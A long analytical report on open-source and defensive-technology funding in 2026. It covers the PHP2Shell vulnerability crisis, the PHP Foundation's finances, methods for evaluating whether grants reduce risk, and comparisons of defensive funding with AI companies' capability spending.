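### The PHP emergency

PHP runs on roughly 70 percent of the websites whose server-side language is known, according to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026). News reports often give this figure as 70 percent of all websites.

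On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run their own code on a website's server. Each flaw has a severity score of 9.2 out of 10 (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). If a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, one flaw could leave half-finished data that PHP later treated as valid. The other could make PHP use memory that belonged to an earlier request. The press called the attack PHP2Shell.

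Details had begun to spread online the day before, two days ahead of the planned release, so website owners learned of the danger before they had a fix. Hundreds of sites went offline. German federal, state and local authorities took down their sites, including police sites, as a precaution, according to Knebel (2026), in *Der Staat fährt schwarz. Oktober 2026 im E-Government-Rückblick*. Knebel argues that without a software bill of materials, an authority can do little except take its sites offline, which is a good argument for the work that Alpha-Omega funded at Python.

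Cloudflare soon counted millions of attempted attacks. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded so far, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. But within days, attackers reached password data and login secrets at a European government body, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). A suspected China-linked attacker using AI took full control of 25 servers and broke into a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026).

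In November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, including one left over from an incomplete October repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Site owners who had updated promptly in October had to update again. The project no longer releases updates for PHP 8.1 or older.

### A warning from 2024

In 2024, a PHP Foundation contractor found the first signs of the memory-limit flaw while repairing another problem from the German-funded audit, according to the foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team suspected that an attacker might exploit the flaw but couldn't show how.

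Every repair would have broken existing programs, created new ways to crash PHP, or required changes to many extensions written by outsiders. The team decided by consensus, and the few people who understood this part of PHP had plenty of other work. The repair stalled and restarted over many months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

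On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif showed that a stranger could use the flaw to run code. Calif was auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, the programme OpenAI helps fund. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and later that month the security company Wiz found another way to exploit it. Fixing the flaw became the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation, and several people worked on it full-time, eventually through weekends.

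The foundation says this would have been impossible without its funding. It was appealing for donations at the time, but the claim is believable, since few volunteers can leave their jobs for ten weeks. Paying for discovery also helped, because Calif's demonstration made a theoretical worry urgent, which an earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos apparently hadn't done.

Funding more salaries might have shortened the delay, but it wouldn't have settled the argument over which programs to break. The foundation doesn't govern PHP, and the security team operates separately, so a donor couldn't have secured a decision by funding the foundation. The security team has since started moving towards majority votes.

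### What PHP had to live on

| Year | Donated to the PHP Foundation | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | $712,484 | $133,285 |
| 2023 | $478,767 | $275,181 |
| 2024 | $683,550 | $635,487 |
| 2025 | $730,534 | $784,376 |

These figures, from the PHP Foundation (2026), add up to $2.6 million in donations since it began. Its biggest sponsors in 2025 were the Sovereign Tech Agency, the programming-tool company JetBrains and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. The foundation ended that year with 11 contractors, and its developers had written about 42 percent of the changes to PHP's core. It spent more than it took in because it chose to draw on its reserves to keep its contractors.

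By October 2026, the PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to its executive director, Elizabeth Barron, in Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). PHP was getting nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, but the number of people reviewing them had not doubled.

Two days after the release, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published Quintin (2026), *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*. Quintin writes that PHP depends on a few volunteers, without mentioning the contractors, and concludes that corporations should contribute money and people. The call for people matters because the repair stalled partly for lack of specialists.

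The guest article that OpenSSF published recommends paying for the expertise, testing and maintenance needed after an audit. It gives equal weight to getting fixes installed on the systems people use. PHP's developers can't update other people's servers, so hosting companies and public bodies also need staff to install the fixes.

### Athena and Akrites

Some companies are trying to save maintainers' time by sorting bug reports before they arrive. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard, merges duplicates, sends reports in batches and prepares patches. By late June 2026 it had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Maintainers may not have accepted all of these patches.

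Athena also plans to build strengthened versions of affected programs before anyone publishes the flaws. These could protect users while a maintainer works on a repair. But if only the coalition's members get them, everyone else will have to wait.

The Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of June. Akrites provides a shared team to respond to security incidents and a standard process for reporting flaws privately, which should especially help projects with no security team of their own. It doesn't appear to have published how many reports or patches it has handled. Neither coalition seems to have published a budget or explained how its members share the costs, so outsiders can't tell whether maintainers receive any cash.

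Good patches could save maintainers a lot of work, although someone still has to review each one and maintain the changed code. The coalitions could also duplicate each other's work, and getting the same flaw from several clearinghouses would be no better for a maintainer than getting it from several researchers. Poireault counts at least five of these efforts announced within two months, and the US government launched a vulnerability clearinghouse of its own in July.

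### Paperwork, famous projects and free riders

One objection to cash grants is that volunteers who enjoy writing code may not want to sign government contracts, keep accounts and file progress reports. A host organisation can take over much of this work. The PHP Foundation pays its host 10 percent of donations to handle contracts, expenses and government requirements, and payment charges brought its total fees to about 12 percent in 2025. That seems a fair price, but a lone maintainer still has to find a host and agree to take on paid obligations.

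Another objection is that the money reaches famous projects first. Python and PHP have foundations that can apply for a grant and employ someone, while a volunteer who maintains a small library may not know the grant exists. Funding the famous projects first is still sensible up to a point, because one repair in PHP can protect millions of websites. Funders also can't pay everyone, since $10,000 for each of the more than 361,000 packages in PHP's directory would cost over $3.6 billion.

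One partial solution is for well-known organisations to help smaller ones. The PHP Foundation's new security team is supposed to support projects with few maintainers and find solutions for those with none. Funders also need better ways to find important but obscure code, and deep funding tries to do this with dependency graphs. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* proposes that such a fund start by identifying the European Union's most critical open-source dependencies.

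Many people also object that companies which profit from free software should pay for it themselves. Some do pay, including PHP's main sponsors and the seven companies behind the $12.5 million, several of which sell the AI models whose output now fills maintainers' inboxes. The PHP Foundation asks corporate members for $12,000 to $100,000 a year, but membership is voluntary, and the foundation had substantially fewer sponsors in 2025 than in 2024. Each company can still let its competitors pay, as with the file-unpacking library, so public money is reasonable while companies pay too little.

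Governments also use open-source software heavily. Germany is spending €108 million over four years to move federal websites to a system written in PHP, according to *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (Bergmann, 2026). One percent of that would provide €270,000 a year, more than the €205,000 the Sovereign Tech Agency invested in PHP in 2023 and 2024 combined. Knebel accuses the state of free riding and suggests buying maintenance through public contracts. If every bidder for a government website had to include a contribution, no company would lose the contract because it contributed. The contract would also have to list which projects get the money, because a web designer is unlikely to know which of a site's hundreds of components most needs help.

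## How to tell whether a grant reduced risk

Any claim that a grant reduced risk requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the money, which nobody can observe. For example, the PHP Foundation says it could not have carried out its ten-week repair effort without donations, but nobody can observe those same ten weeks without them.

Whether a grant reduced risk depends on whether the work would have happened anyway (additionality) and whether it made harm less likely or less severe. If a phone maker would have paid to rewrite the file-unpacking library a year later, the grant added one year of protection. How much the work reduced harm depends on who uses it.

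In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Sabrina Howell warns that a programme may subsidise only the best projects, which private investors would have backed anyway. Such a programme would have many successes but little additionality, because the projects would have gone ahead without its grants.

| Method | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trace one tool from grant to users | Records of payments, releases and installations | The work might have happened without the grant |
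| Compare funded projects with similar unfunded ones | Data on both groups, preferably from before the grants | Funders may pick projects that were already improving |
| Compare applicants just above and below the cut-off | A ranked list with many near misses | The result may not hold for outstanding or weak applicants |
| Draw lots among good proposals | More good proposals than money | A small lottery can miss a real effect |

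### Following one tool

*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund paid for work on 122 known bugs in curl, whose library has over 20 billion installations. An evaluator could check how many of those bugs the team fixed, find the release that contains each fix, and estimate how many devices run it. This method costs little, works for a single grant, and shows where a failed grant went wrong.

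A record of the bugs fixed under a contract doesn't show whether curl's maintainers would have fixed them unpaid. An evaluator could check how old the bugs were, since one left untouched for five years probably wasn't about to be fixed, and compare them with bugs outside the contract. Funders also prefer to trace their successes, so the evaluator should pick the grants at random.

### Funded and unfunded software

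The Atlantic Council's *O$$ Security* (2024) looked for a link between funding and security across many projects. The think tank's researchers took the 1,000 most popular Python packages on PyPI and the 1,000 most popular JavaScript packages on npm. They used a program called funder-finder to search for signs of six kinds of support, including sponsorship through GitHub, donations through Open Collective and payments from Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers. They measured security with OpenSSF's Scorecard, which automatically scores a project from zero to ten on practices such as reviewing code before accepting it.

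Python projects funded through Tidelift, Open Collective or GitHub sponsorship of their organisation scored about one point or more above unfunded ones. Among npm projects, only Open Collective and GitHub sponsorship of the organisation were associated with better scores overall. Average scores were also higher for Python projects with at least two funding sources and npm projects with at least three. The researchers' short answer was that more money "kind of" means better security.

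That caution is right, because the data come from a single point in time and well-run projects may be better at attracting money. Tidelift also requires its projects to have a security policy, and Scorecard gives credit for a policy file with the right name, so part of the higher score may reflect the funder's terms. An audit that led to the repair of ten serious flaws might not change the score.

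Tidelift's own figures give some evidence that the payments came before the higher scores. According to the Atlantic Council, the scores of 26 projects Tidelift paid rose steadily over 20 months, while those of other projects stayed flat or fell. But Tidelift was paying those maintainers specifically to raise their scores, so the result is weak evidence of what general donations achieve.

Scorecard seems to measure something useful. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) examined about 146,000 npm packages and found that those with higher scores had fewer known open vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies sooner. The link between higher scores and faster repair of vulnerable dependencies was less convincing, because it may have come from other differences between the projects.

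Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the Sovereign Tech Agency, compared 12 code repositories from four early grantees (PyPI, RubyGems, Fortran and curl) with 62 unfunded repositories over time. The study matched repositories taking into account how much other software depended on each one. The method first estimates patterns that the unfunded repositories share, such as a general rise in activity. It then measures how closely each funded repository followed those patterns before its contract, and uses this to project what would have happened without the money. The estimated effect is the difference between the real figures and that projection.

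| Quarterly activity | Estimated change | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | Yes |
| Accepted code changes | +176% | Yes |
| Commits (saved edits to the code) | +144% | Yes |
| Proposed code changes | +138% | Yes |
| Closed issues | +127% | No |
| Contributors | +3% | No |
| Releases | −48% | No, narrowly |

The percentages in the last three rows are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates. Domenech Burin treats even the significant results only as signs of the direction of an effect, because the margins of error are wide. The study had only 12 funded repositories, so the lack of a significant result for closed issues doesn't show that the money had no effect on them. The possible fall in releases deserves a follow-up, since users usually get fixes through new releases.

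The study is more rigorous than most funders' reports, but none of its seven outcomes measures security. A contract that pays people to write code should produce more code. The data description also contains an error, because the 54 quarters of pre-funding records it lists, starting in 2015, would put the first contracts in 2028.

Comparing funded projects with unfunded ones would also understate a grant's benefit when the funded work is a public good. If a grant makes PyPI safer, for example, unfunded Python packages become safer too.

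### Just above and just below the line

The best comparison group for the German fund would be applicants that nearly won. Domenech Burin couldn't use them because they had not agreed to let researchers use their data.

Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, had access to rankings of small American energy companies that applied for grants. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office set the number. If there was money for two awards, the companies in second and third place were probably about equally good, but only the second-place company received a grant, of up to $150,000. Comparing many such pairs is close to running an experiment.

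The patent analysis used 5,021 applications in 428 competitions between 1995 and 2013. A first award increased a company's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250 percent. It also raised employment by about 19 percent and revenue by 15 percent. An earlier version of the research, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), found that an award raised a company's chance of later raising venture capital from 10 to 19 percent.

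Companies could then apply for a second award of up to $1 million, which had much weaker effects. It doubled citation-weighted patents but had no detectable effect on employment or revenue. There were too few applicants per competition to use the cut-off, so Howell compared winners with losers directly. That comparison tends to overstate the grant's effect, because the winners were probably better companies to begin with. The lack of detectable growth is therefore stronger evidence that the second award did little to help companies grow.

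The method would work for any defensive funder with enough ranked applicants. Britain's Alignment Project, for example, funded 60 of 101 shortlisted proposals, and the other 41 could serve as a comparison group if the panel kept its scores. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself, so it has no ready list of applicants it narrowly rejected.

The size of the effects carries over much less well to d/acc grants, because an energy company can patent an invention and sell it, whereas many d/acc projects give theirs away. Howell also had no data on whether anyone deployed the technology and couldn't link particular patents to the funded research. But the first-stage award helped young companies most, and its effect on patents shrank with each award a company had already won. This gives defensive funders a good reason to look for newcomers, although it doesn't prove that newcomers' products,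 such as air filters, will prevent more disease.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), a later cut-off study, comes closer to measuring adoption. It compared two kinds of US Air Force award among 2,283 companies that had never won one before. When companies could propose their own ideas, winning raised their chance of later getting a regular military contract by 11.4 percentage points, or 69 percent of the average rate. Awards for narrowly specified products had no such effect. Defensive funders should probably leave some room for ideas they didn't ask for, though a foundation that funds a hospital's security tool usually can't become a buyer of it, as the Air Force could with the products it funded.

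Even a good cut-off study can miss a grant's benefits to others. Cohen et al. (2026) argue that the energy awards can stimulate related innovation at other companies. If some of those companies had applied and lost, comparing winners with losers would understate the awards' effect.

### Drawing lots

In the energy competitions, an applicant's rank did not predict its later success. If reviewers can't tell which of several good proposals is best, a funder loses little by choosing among them at random, and the proposals not chosen form a comparison group that differs from the winners only by chance.

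The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing this in 2013 with the proposals that remained after reviewers had removed the weaker ones. The Oxford research centre HERC describes a study that followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Funded applicants published 5 percent fewer papers than unfunded ones. The range of plausible results ran from 33 percent fewer to 39 percent more, so the study doesn't show whether funding helped.

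Small samples are a common problem. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* that a call with 100 applications and a 10 percent success rate produces only ten awards to study. Suppose 20 percent of unfunded security tools find regular users and a grant raises that to 30 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the improvement, a trial would need about 390 funded and 390 unfunded projects. The American energy programme was large enough for such a trial. No defensive funder described so far supports nearly that many security tools, so several would have to pool their results.

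Lotteries would suit small, similar grants such as GitHub's $10,000 awards, if more good projects apply than GitHub can fund. They would make no sense in an emergency like PHP's, when a funder already knows which repair is urgent.

### Why counting disasters doesn't work

Suppose an engineered outbreak has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a grant pays for a defence that halves the chance. The probability of five years without an outbreak is:

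Without the defence: 0.99⁵ = 95.1%

With the defence: 0.995⁵ = 97.5%

Five years without an outbreak are likely whether or not the defence works. Someone who was 50 percent sure that it worked as described should be 50.6 percent sure after five such years. Even if the defence could only be perfect or useless, their confidence would rise only to 51.3 percent. It would take about 300 quiet years for the probability of such a run by luck alone to fall below 5 percent. An outbreak during the five years wouldn't settle the matter either, since a defence that halves the risk still lets some through.

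Counting works better for frequent, separate events. If each of 1,000 hospitals had a 1 percent annual chance of a serious break-in, there would be about 50 break-ins in five years. A defence that halved the risk would reduce that to about 25. A pandemic affects all the hospitals at once, so it provides only one observation.

Even frequent events are hard to interpret, because attackers can change targets. Suppose two groups of hospitals each suffer ten break-ins a year. One group installs a new grant-funded defence, and its break-ins fall to four while the other group's rise to 16. The protected hospitals now have 75 percent fewer break-ins than the others, but the total is still 20. An evaluator who compared only the two groups would credit the grant with a large reduction in harm, when it had only shifted break-ins to the other hospitals.

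Successful prevention may also leave no record. A server's log may show an attack that failed, but not a criminal who noticed that the system was up to date and never tried. A tool that finds flaws may help attackers as well as defenders, so an evaluator has to subtract any harm it makes easier, which a count of repaired flaws leaves out.

### Measures that can stand in for risk

Funders can't wait for disasters to find out whether a grant reduced risk, so they need measures that change sooner and are plausibly linked to harm. Each measure covers only some of the steps between a grant and lower risk.

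Zahan and Williams measure repair time, which is how long a package keeps using a vulnerable component after a fixed version is available. They cite an industry estimate that the average repair time rose from under 25 days in 2017 to over 400 in 2024, so a grant could make a large, visible difference. But 85 percent of the packages in their initial data had no repair time, because their components had no reported vulnerabilities or the vulnerabilities remained unpatched.

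Average repair time can make a bad project look good if it leaves out unrepaired flaws. A team that fixes two of ten flaws in ten days and ignores the rest appears four times faster than a team that fixes all ten in 40 days. A fairer measure would be the share of all reported flaws repaired within, say, 90 days, given alongside the total number of reports, as Glasswing's public counts allow.

The **share of systems protected** measures adoption much better than downloads do, since one company may download a program thousands of times and another may download it once for thousands of machines. For PHP, this share would be the number of servers with the repaired version divided by all servers that run PHP. Coverage of 95 percent is less reassuring for DNA screening than for air filters, because an attacker can seek out the unscreened 5 percent.

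To test whether a grant made a program harder to attack, a funder can give the same skilled team the same budget to attack the old and new versions, and record how much time and money each successful attack takes. ARIA's red team could produce this kind of evidence if it also attacked the software that each verified component is meant to replace. The funder should repeat the test as AI models improve, because an attack that costs $100,000 this year may cost far less next year. If a tool might help both attackers and defenders, the funder could test it with each group separately and compare how much they gain.

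Air disinfection is one of the few defences whose effect on harm researchers can measure directly, because ordinary respiratory infections are common. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* reports a randomised trial of lamps in the shared spaces of homes for older people. The trial recorded 596 infections. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) gives the main result as 3.81 infections per zone in each six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

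A secondary analysis of the whole study found 12.2 percent fewer infections, a statistically significant difference. That is encouraging, but the main result should carry more weight because the more analyses researchers run, the more likely they are to get a positive result by chance.

A British randomised trial compared 48 nursing homes that received HEPA air purifiers with 47 that did not, and found no evidence that the purifiers reduced winter respiratory infections, according to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes*. CIDRAP also stresses that the devices have to be used properly. For a funder, how well they work when busy staff use them matters more than laboratory performance.

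Balvi and other supporters of clean air can't assume that removing germs from a room's air will greatly reduce illness. But neither trial shows that cleaner air is useless in a pandemic. Residents can catch infections in rooms without a lamp, for example, and another germ might spread differently.

Evidence for far-UVC is more limited. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month study of 12 Danish care homes with 635 residents. Ten homes continued as usual, one received far-UVC lamps in its common rooms, and one received them in both common rooms and residents' rooms. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and one researcher works for UV Medico, which sells such lamps. Each treated group had only one home, so a single local outbreak could cause a difference between groups. The researchers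 ran the study partly to help decide whether a randomised trial was worthwhile, and a foundation that wants to know whether far-UVC works could pay for that trial.

### What funders have published

Most funders' reports include none of these measures. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes "concrete security improvements" from the third session of its fund, but the figures it leads with (67 projects, 98 maintainers and $670,000) show who took part and what GitHub paid. To show an effect, GitHub could publish each project's repair times for the year before and the year after the session, with the same data for similar applicants it turned away.

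Besides the comparison of 12 repositories, the Sovereign Tech Agency has published evaluations of its pilot round and its fellowships for maintainers, based on interviews and similar methods. Domenech Burin suggests grouping contracts by purpose in future, so that evaluators would judge a grant for clearing old bugs by the number of bugs closed and a security grant by a different measure. That would be a clear improvement on using the same seven measures for every contract.

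Gitcoin made the only proposal written specifically for d/acc. In April 2026, Owocki (2026), in *d/acc Ecosystem*, suggested judging projects by five criteria:

- how clearly they identify a threat, and how severe and likely it is
- how much they help defence compared with attack
- whether ordinary people can afford and use them
- whether they make larger systems less dependent on a single part
- whether they have already shown results.

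The criteria would help a funder reject weak proposals. Owocki also acknowledges the difficulties, including that a defence may take decades to prove its worth. But the proposal sets no weights or minimum scores, so two reviewers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same AI scanner. The file-unpacking library could do well on the first four criteria before any phone maker had installed it. Only the fifth requires results, which a defence against a rare pandemic may not be able to show.

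None of the five criteria covers whether somebody else would have paid. A popular encryption tool with several wealthy sponsors could meet all five, even if another grant would change nothing. Gitcoin appears to have dropped its d/acc campaigns within three months, so it probably never tested the criteria on a funding round.

A better model from outside defence is the Austrian Science Fund's evaluation of its 1000 Ideas programme, carried out with the consultancy Technopolis. The programme gives €50,000–175,000 to risky research and uses a lottery to choose among proposals that a jury considers fundable. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that the evaluators studied unfunded applicants as well as winners. About a quarter of the winners said they had not achieved their original aims, though some of those failures led to new methods or collaborations.

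Much of this would cost funders little if they planned it before awarding the money. They could record repair times or infection rates at the start, keep the reviewers' rankings, and ask every applicant for permission to follow the project whether or not it gets funded. That last step would have given the German evaluation the comparison group it lacked.

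## How the sums compare with investment in AI capability

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend about $730 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026. Funders of defensive technology will award between $160 million and $2.1 billion that year, depending mostly on whether research on AI models counts as defence. The companies' spending would be roughly 350 to 4,600 times the defensive funding. Fairer measures of investment in AI capability give much lower ratios.

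### Counting rules

Figures are for 2026 unless stated otherwise, and the defensive totals include only cash. Currency conversions assume round rates of $1.33 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

Funders publish their awards far more often than their payments, so each grant counts here in full in the year it was awarded. This overstates how much funders paid out in 2026. For example, Coefficient Giving's multi-year grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI total $138 million, but about $58 million would go out in the first year if it paid each grant in equal yearly instalments.

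Money that passes from one funder to another should count once, though outsiders can't always tell when that has happened. If one of Coefficient Giving's outside donors also took advice from Longview, both organisations might report the same gift.

### Defensive funding in 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* comes closest to publishing a total for the field. Its estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, more than three times its total for 2025. The *Bulletin* notes that most of the growth comes from donors who have been in the field for years, and that AI's new prominence has not yet brought in many new ones.

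Much of the $1.8 billion is a forecast. The Longview figure is double what it gave in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is based on $130 million that the *Bulletin* treats as already granted, although Zaremba said in June that those grants were still being finalised. Another $100 million is what Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give. Its interests include the welfare of AI systems, which does little to protect people.

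The *Bulletin* also covers only private AI safety funders, so the high estimate adds biosecurity, open-source security and government programmes. The low estimate includes only protective tools and excludes research on AI models, policy and training.

| Source of the money | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI safety funders | $21 million | $1,750 million |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $66 million | $150 million |
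| ARIA, cybersecurity projects | $29 million | $29 million |
| AI companies and the Sovereign Tech Agency, open-source security | $27 million | $27 million |
| Smaller security funds | $11 million | $11 million |
| ARPA-H, UPGRADE | $7 million | $50 million |
| UK Alignment Project | None | $36 million |
| Total | About $160 million | About $2.1 billion |

The high estimate in the first row leaves out Manifund, BlueDot Impact and Lightcone Commons because at least some of their money comes from other funders on the list. The low estimate in that row includes the OpenAI Foundation's award to SecureBio and a small share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving.

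The least certain number in the low column is the $66 million. It is based on the assumption that Coefficient Giving still spends 44 percent of its biosecurity money on protective tools, as it did in the older sample of 24 grants, and it covers the year only up to September. The German agency's $13 million is based on the assumption that the agency kept up its earlier pace. Both columns leave out Balvi and DARPA's software programmes, which don't publish annual figures. The true total for protective tools could therefore be well above $160 million, but the missing money is unlikely to bring it close to $2.1 billion.

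### What counts as investment in capability

Capital spending is the easiest figure to find. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals the four companies' October forecasts at $720–740 billion, of which they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a similar figure and says it is nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

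Most of this money does not pay for making AI more capable. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter. Even the computers built for AI mostly do other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent. Much of the rest served cloud customers or ran systems such as those that choose posts and adverts on social media.

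Capital spending also buys assets that last for years. Google told investors that about 65 percent of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40. If the buildings last 20 years on average, $100 billion spent in those proportions buys assets that lose about $13 billion in value a year. Comparing the whole $100 billion with one year of grants therefore overstates the gap.

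The four companies' spending leaves out other builders. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, and argues that growth in computing power is the main physical driver of progress at the frontier. A data centre that serves adverts today could train a model next year. Capital spending therefore indicates how much capability the industry could build, but greatly overstates what it is investing in capability now.

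Fundraising is a poor measure of spending on AI capability because companies can raise money long before they spend it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, according to *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). The $187 billion total excludes Anthropic's later stock market listing and all other developers.

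Anthropic could keep so much because its revenue covered nearly all its running costs. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of only $693 million for the first half of 2026, which implies running costs of about $17 billion. The company's net loss of $80.7 billion is unsuitable for comparison because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge that reflects the rising value of notes it had issued to investors.

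The fairest comparison is with what developers spend on research, but the public figures for that are the worst. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter spending only matches the third, it will spend about $29 billion for the year, and the two companies together will spend about $79 billion.

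That sum includes the cost of running models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on running them for customers, so about 60 percent of the combined amount went to training. Applying that share to both companies in 2026 gives $47 billion. The share may well have fallen since 2025, because Anthropic's revenue has grown so quickly. But the $47 billion leaves out researchers' salaries and the labs at Google, Meta and xAI. Adding those three labs could roughly double it.

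### Eight ratios

| Measure of capability investment | Amount | Per dollar of defence, low estimate | Per dollar of defence, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four companies | $730 billion | $4,600 | $350 |
| Funding rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic | $187 billion | $1,200 | $89 |
| Computing costs of OpenAI and Anthropic | $79 billion | $490 | $38 |
| Research share of those computing costs | $47 billion | $290 | $22 |

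The largest ratio is about 200 times the smallest, and an advocate could accurately quote either. The bottom row is the best guide, but its ratios would fall to about 200 and 15 if research accounted for only 40 percent of the two companies' computing costs.

The choice between $290 and $22 depends on whether alignment and AI policy count as defence. If they do, the AI companies' own safety research ought to count too, but the companies don't publish what it costs. The $22 is therefore probably too high under that definition, at least for these two companies.

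The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion for health and AI resilience is more than half the size of the $47 billion of research computing. But it is a promise with no timetable, so it is better compared with other commitments. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, 32 times as much. Google has $924 billion in purchase commitments, but adding the two companies' totals would probably count some of the same machines twice, because Anthropic rents computers from Google.

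### One promise, four answers

OpenAI's $1 billion for cyber defenders is more than six times the low estimate, so the comparison depends heavily on how it is counted. OpenAI wants defenders to use it over six months, about four of which fall in 2026.

| How the $1 billion counts in 2026 | Added to defence | Research dollars per dollar of defence, low estimate | The same, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
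| Left out, as a promise of credits | Nothing | $290 | $22 |
| At the running cost in the water utility example | $120 million | $170 | $21 |
| At list price, if defenders use it steadily | $667 million | $57 | $17 |
| At list price, all at once | $1 billion | $41 | $15 |

A single announcement of credits can therefore raise the low estimate of funding for protective tools sevenfold before any water utility has repaired anything. The high estimate rises much less because it starts from a larger total. Excluding the credits understates funding if utilities do use them, but counting them at list price is more misleading.

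### Whether the gap is growing

Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, roughly 1,500 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. If the foundation's commitments reach $1 billion in 2026, the ratio will fall by about half, to roughly 730.

Epoch AI finds that spending on computing grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Over two years, those rates would multiply spending by 16 at Anthropic and by nine at OpenAI, whereas Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments grew sixfold. Safety funding has grown faster than data-centre construction but has probably fallen further behind the companies training the most capable models, which is the more important comparison for anyone worried about what those models can do.

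### Defence that grants don't pay for

Protection also has funding other than grants, so a low ratio of grants to capability spending is less alarming than it would be if grants were the only source. The American cyber defence agency CISA had a budget of roughly $3 billion before the recent cuts, more than the high estimate for all grants combined. Hospitals, banks and health departments also pay for a great deal of protection themselves. Much of this spending would exist without d/acc.

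Some spending on AI capability also improves defence, as Brockman argues and as Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries suggest. OpenAI says its partners now offer more than 35 security products and services built on its cyber models. Businesses will buy many of these without a subsidy, so grant totals don't include them.

If one percent of the $47 billion produced knowledge or tools that protect people, counting that $470 million as defensive spending instead would cut the stricter ratio from 290 to about 74. But the same research also helps attackers, and nobody has a reliable way to divide it between defensive and offensive uses. Anyone who credits a model's defensive uses should also deduct its offensive ones.

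There is a little evidence that defences have held so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who experienced cyber incidents. This is some evidence that ordinary people were not yet suffering a wave of AI-assisted attacks. The polls provide little evidence about water companies, which suffered serious attacks in July, and none about engineered pandemics.

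### Money without enough people to spend it

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving, thinks grantmakers are the scarce resource. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, but very few advisers can find and check projects for them. When Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The foundation had to extend its application deadline because too few people applied.

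A commenter named Scott, who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why, if grantmaking is so hard, a fund that hires part-time recommenders for a month or two can distribute millions. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other donors, some projects fall below the foundation's standard, and others are waiting because nobody has time to review them.

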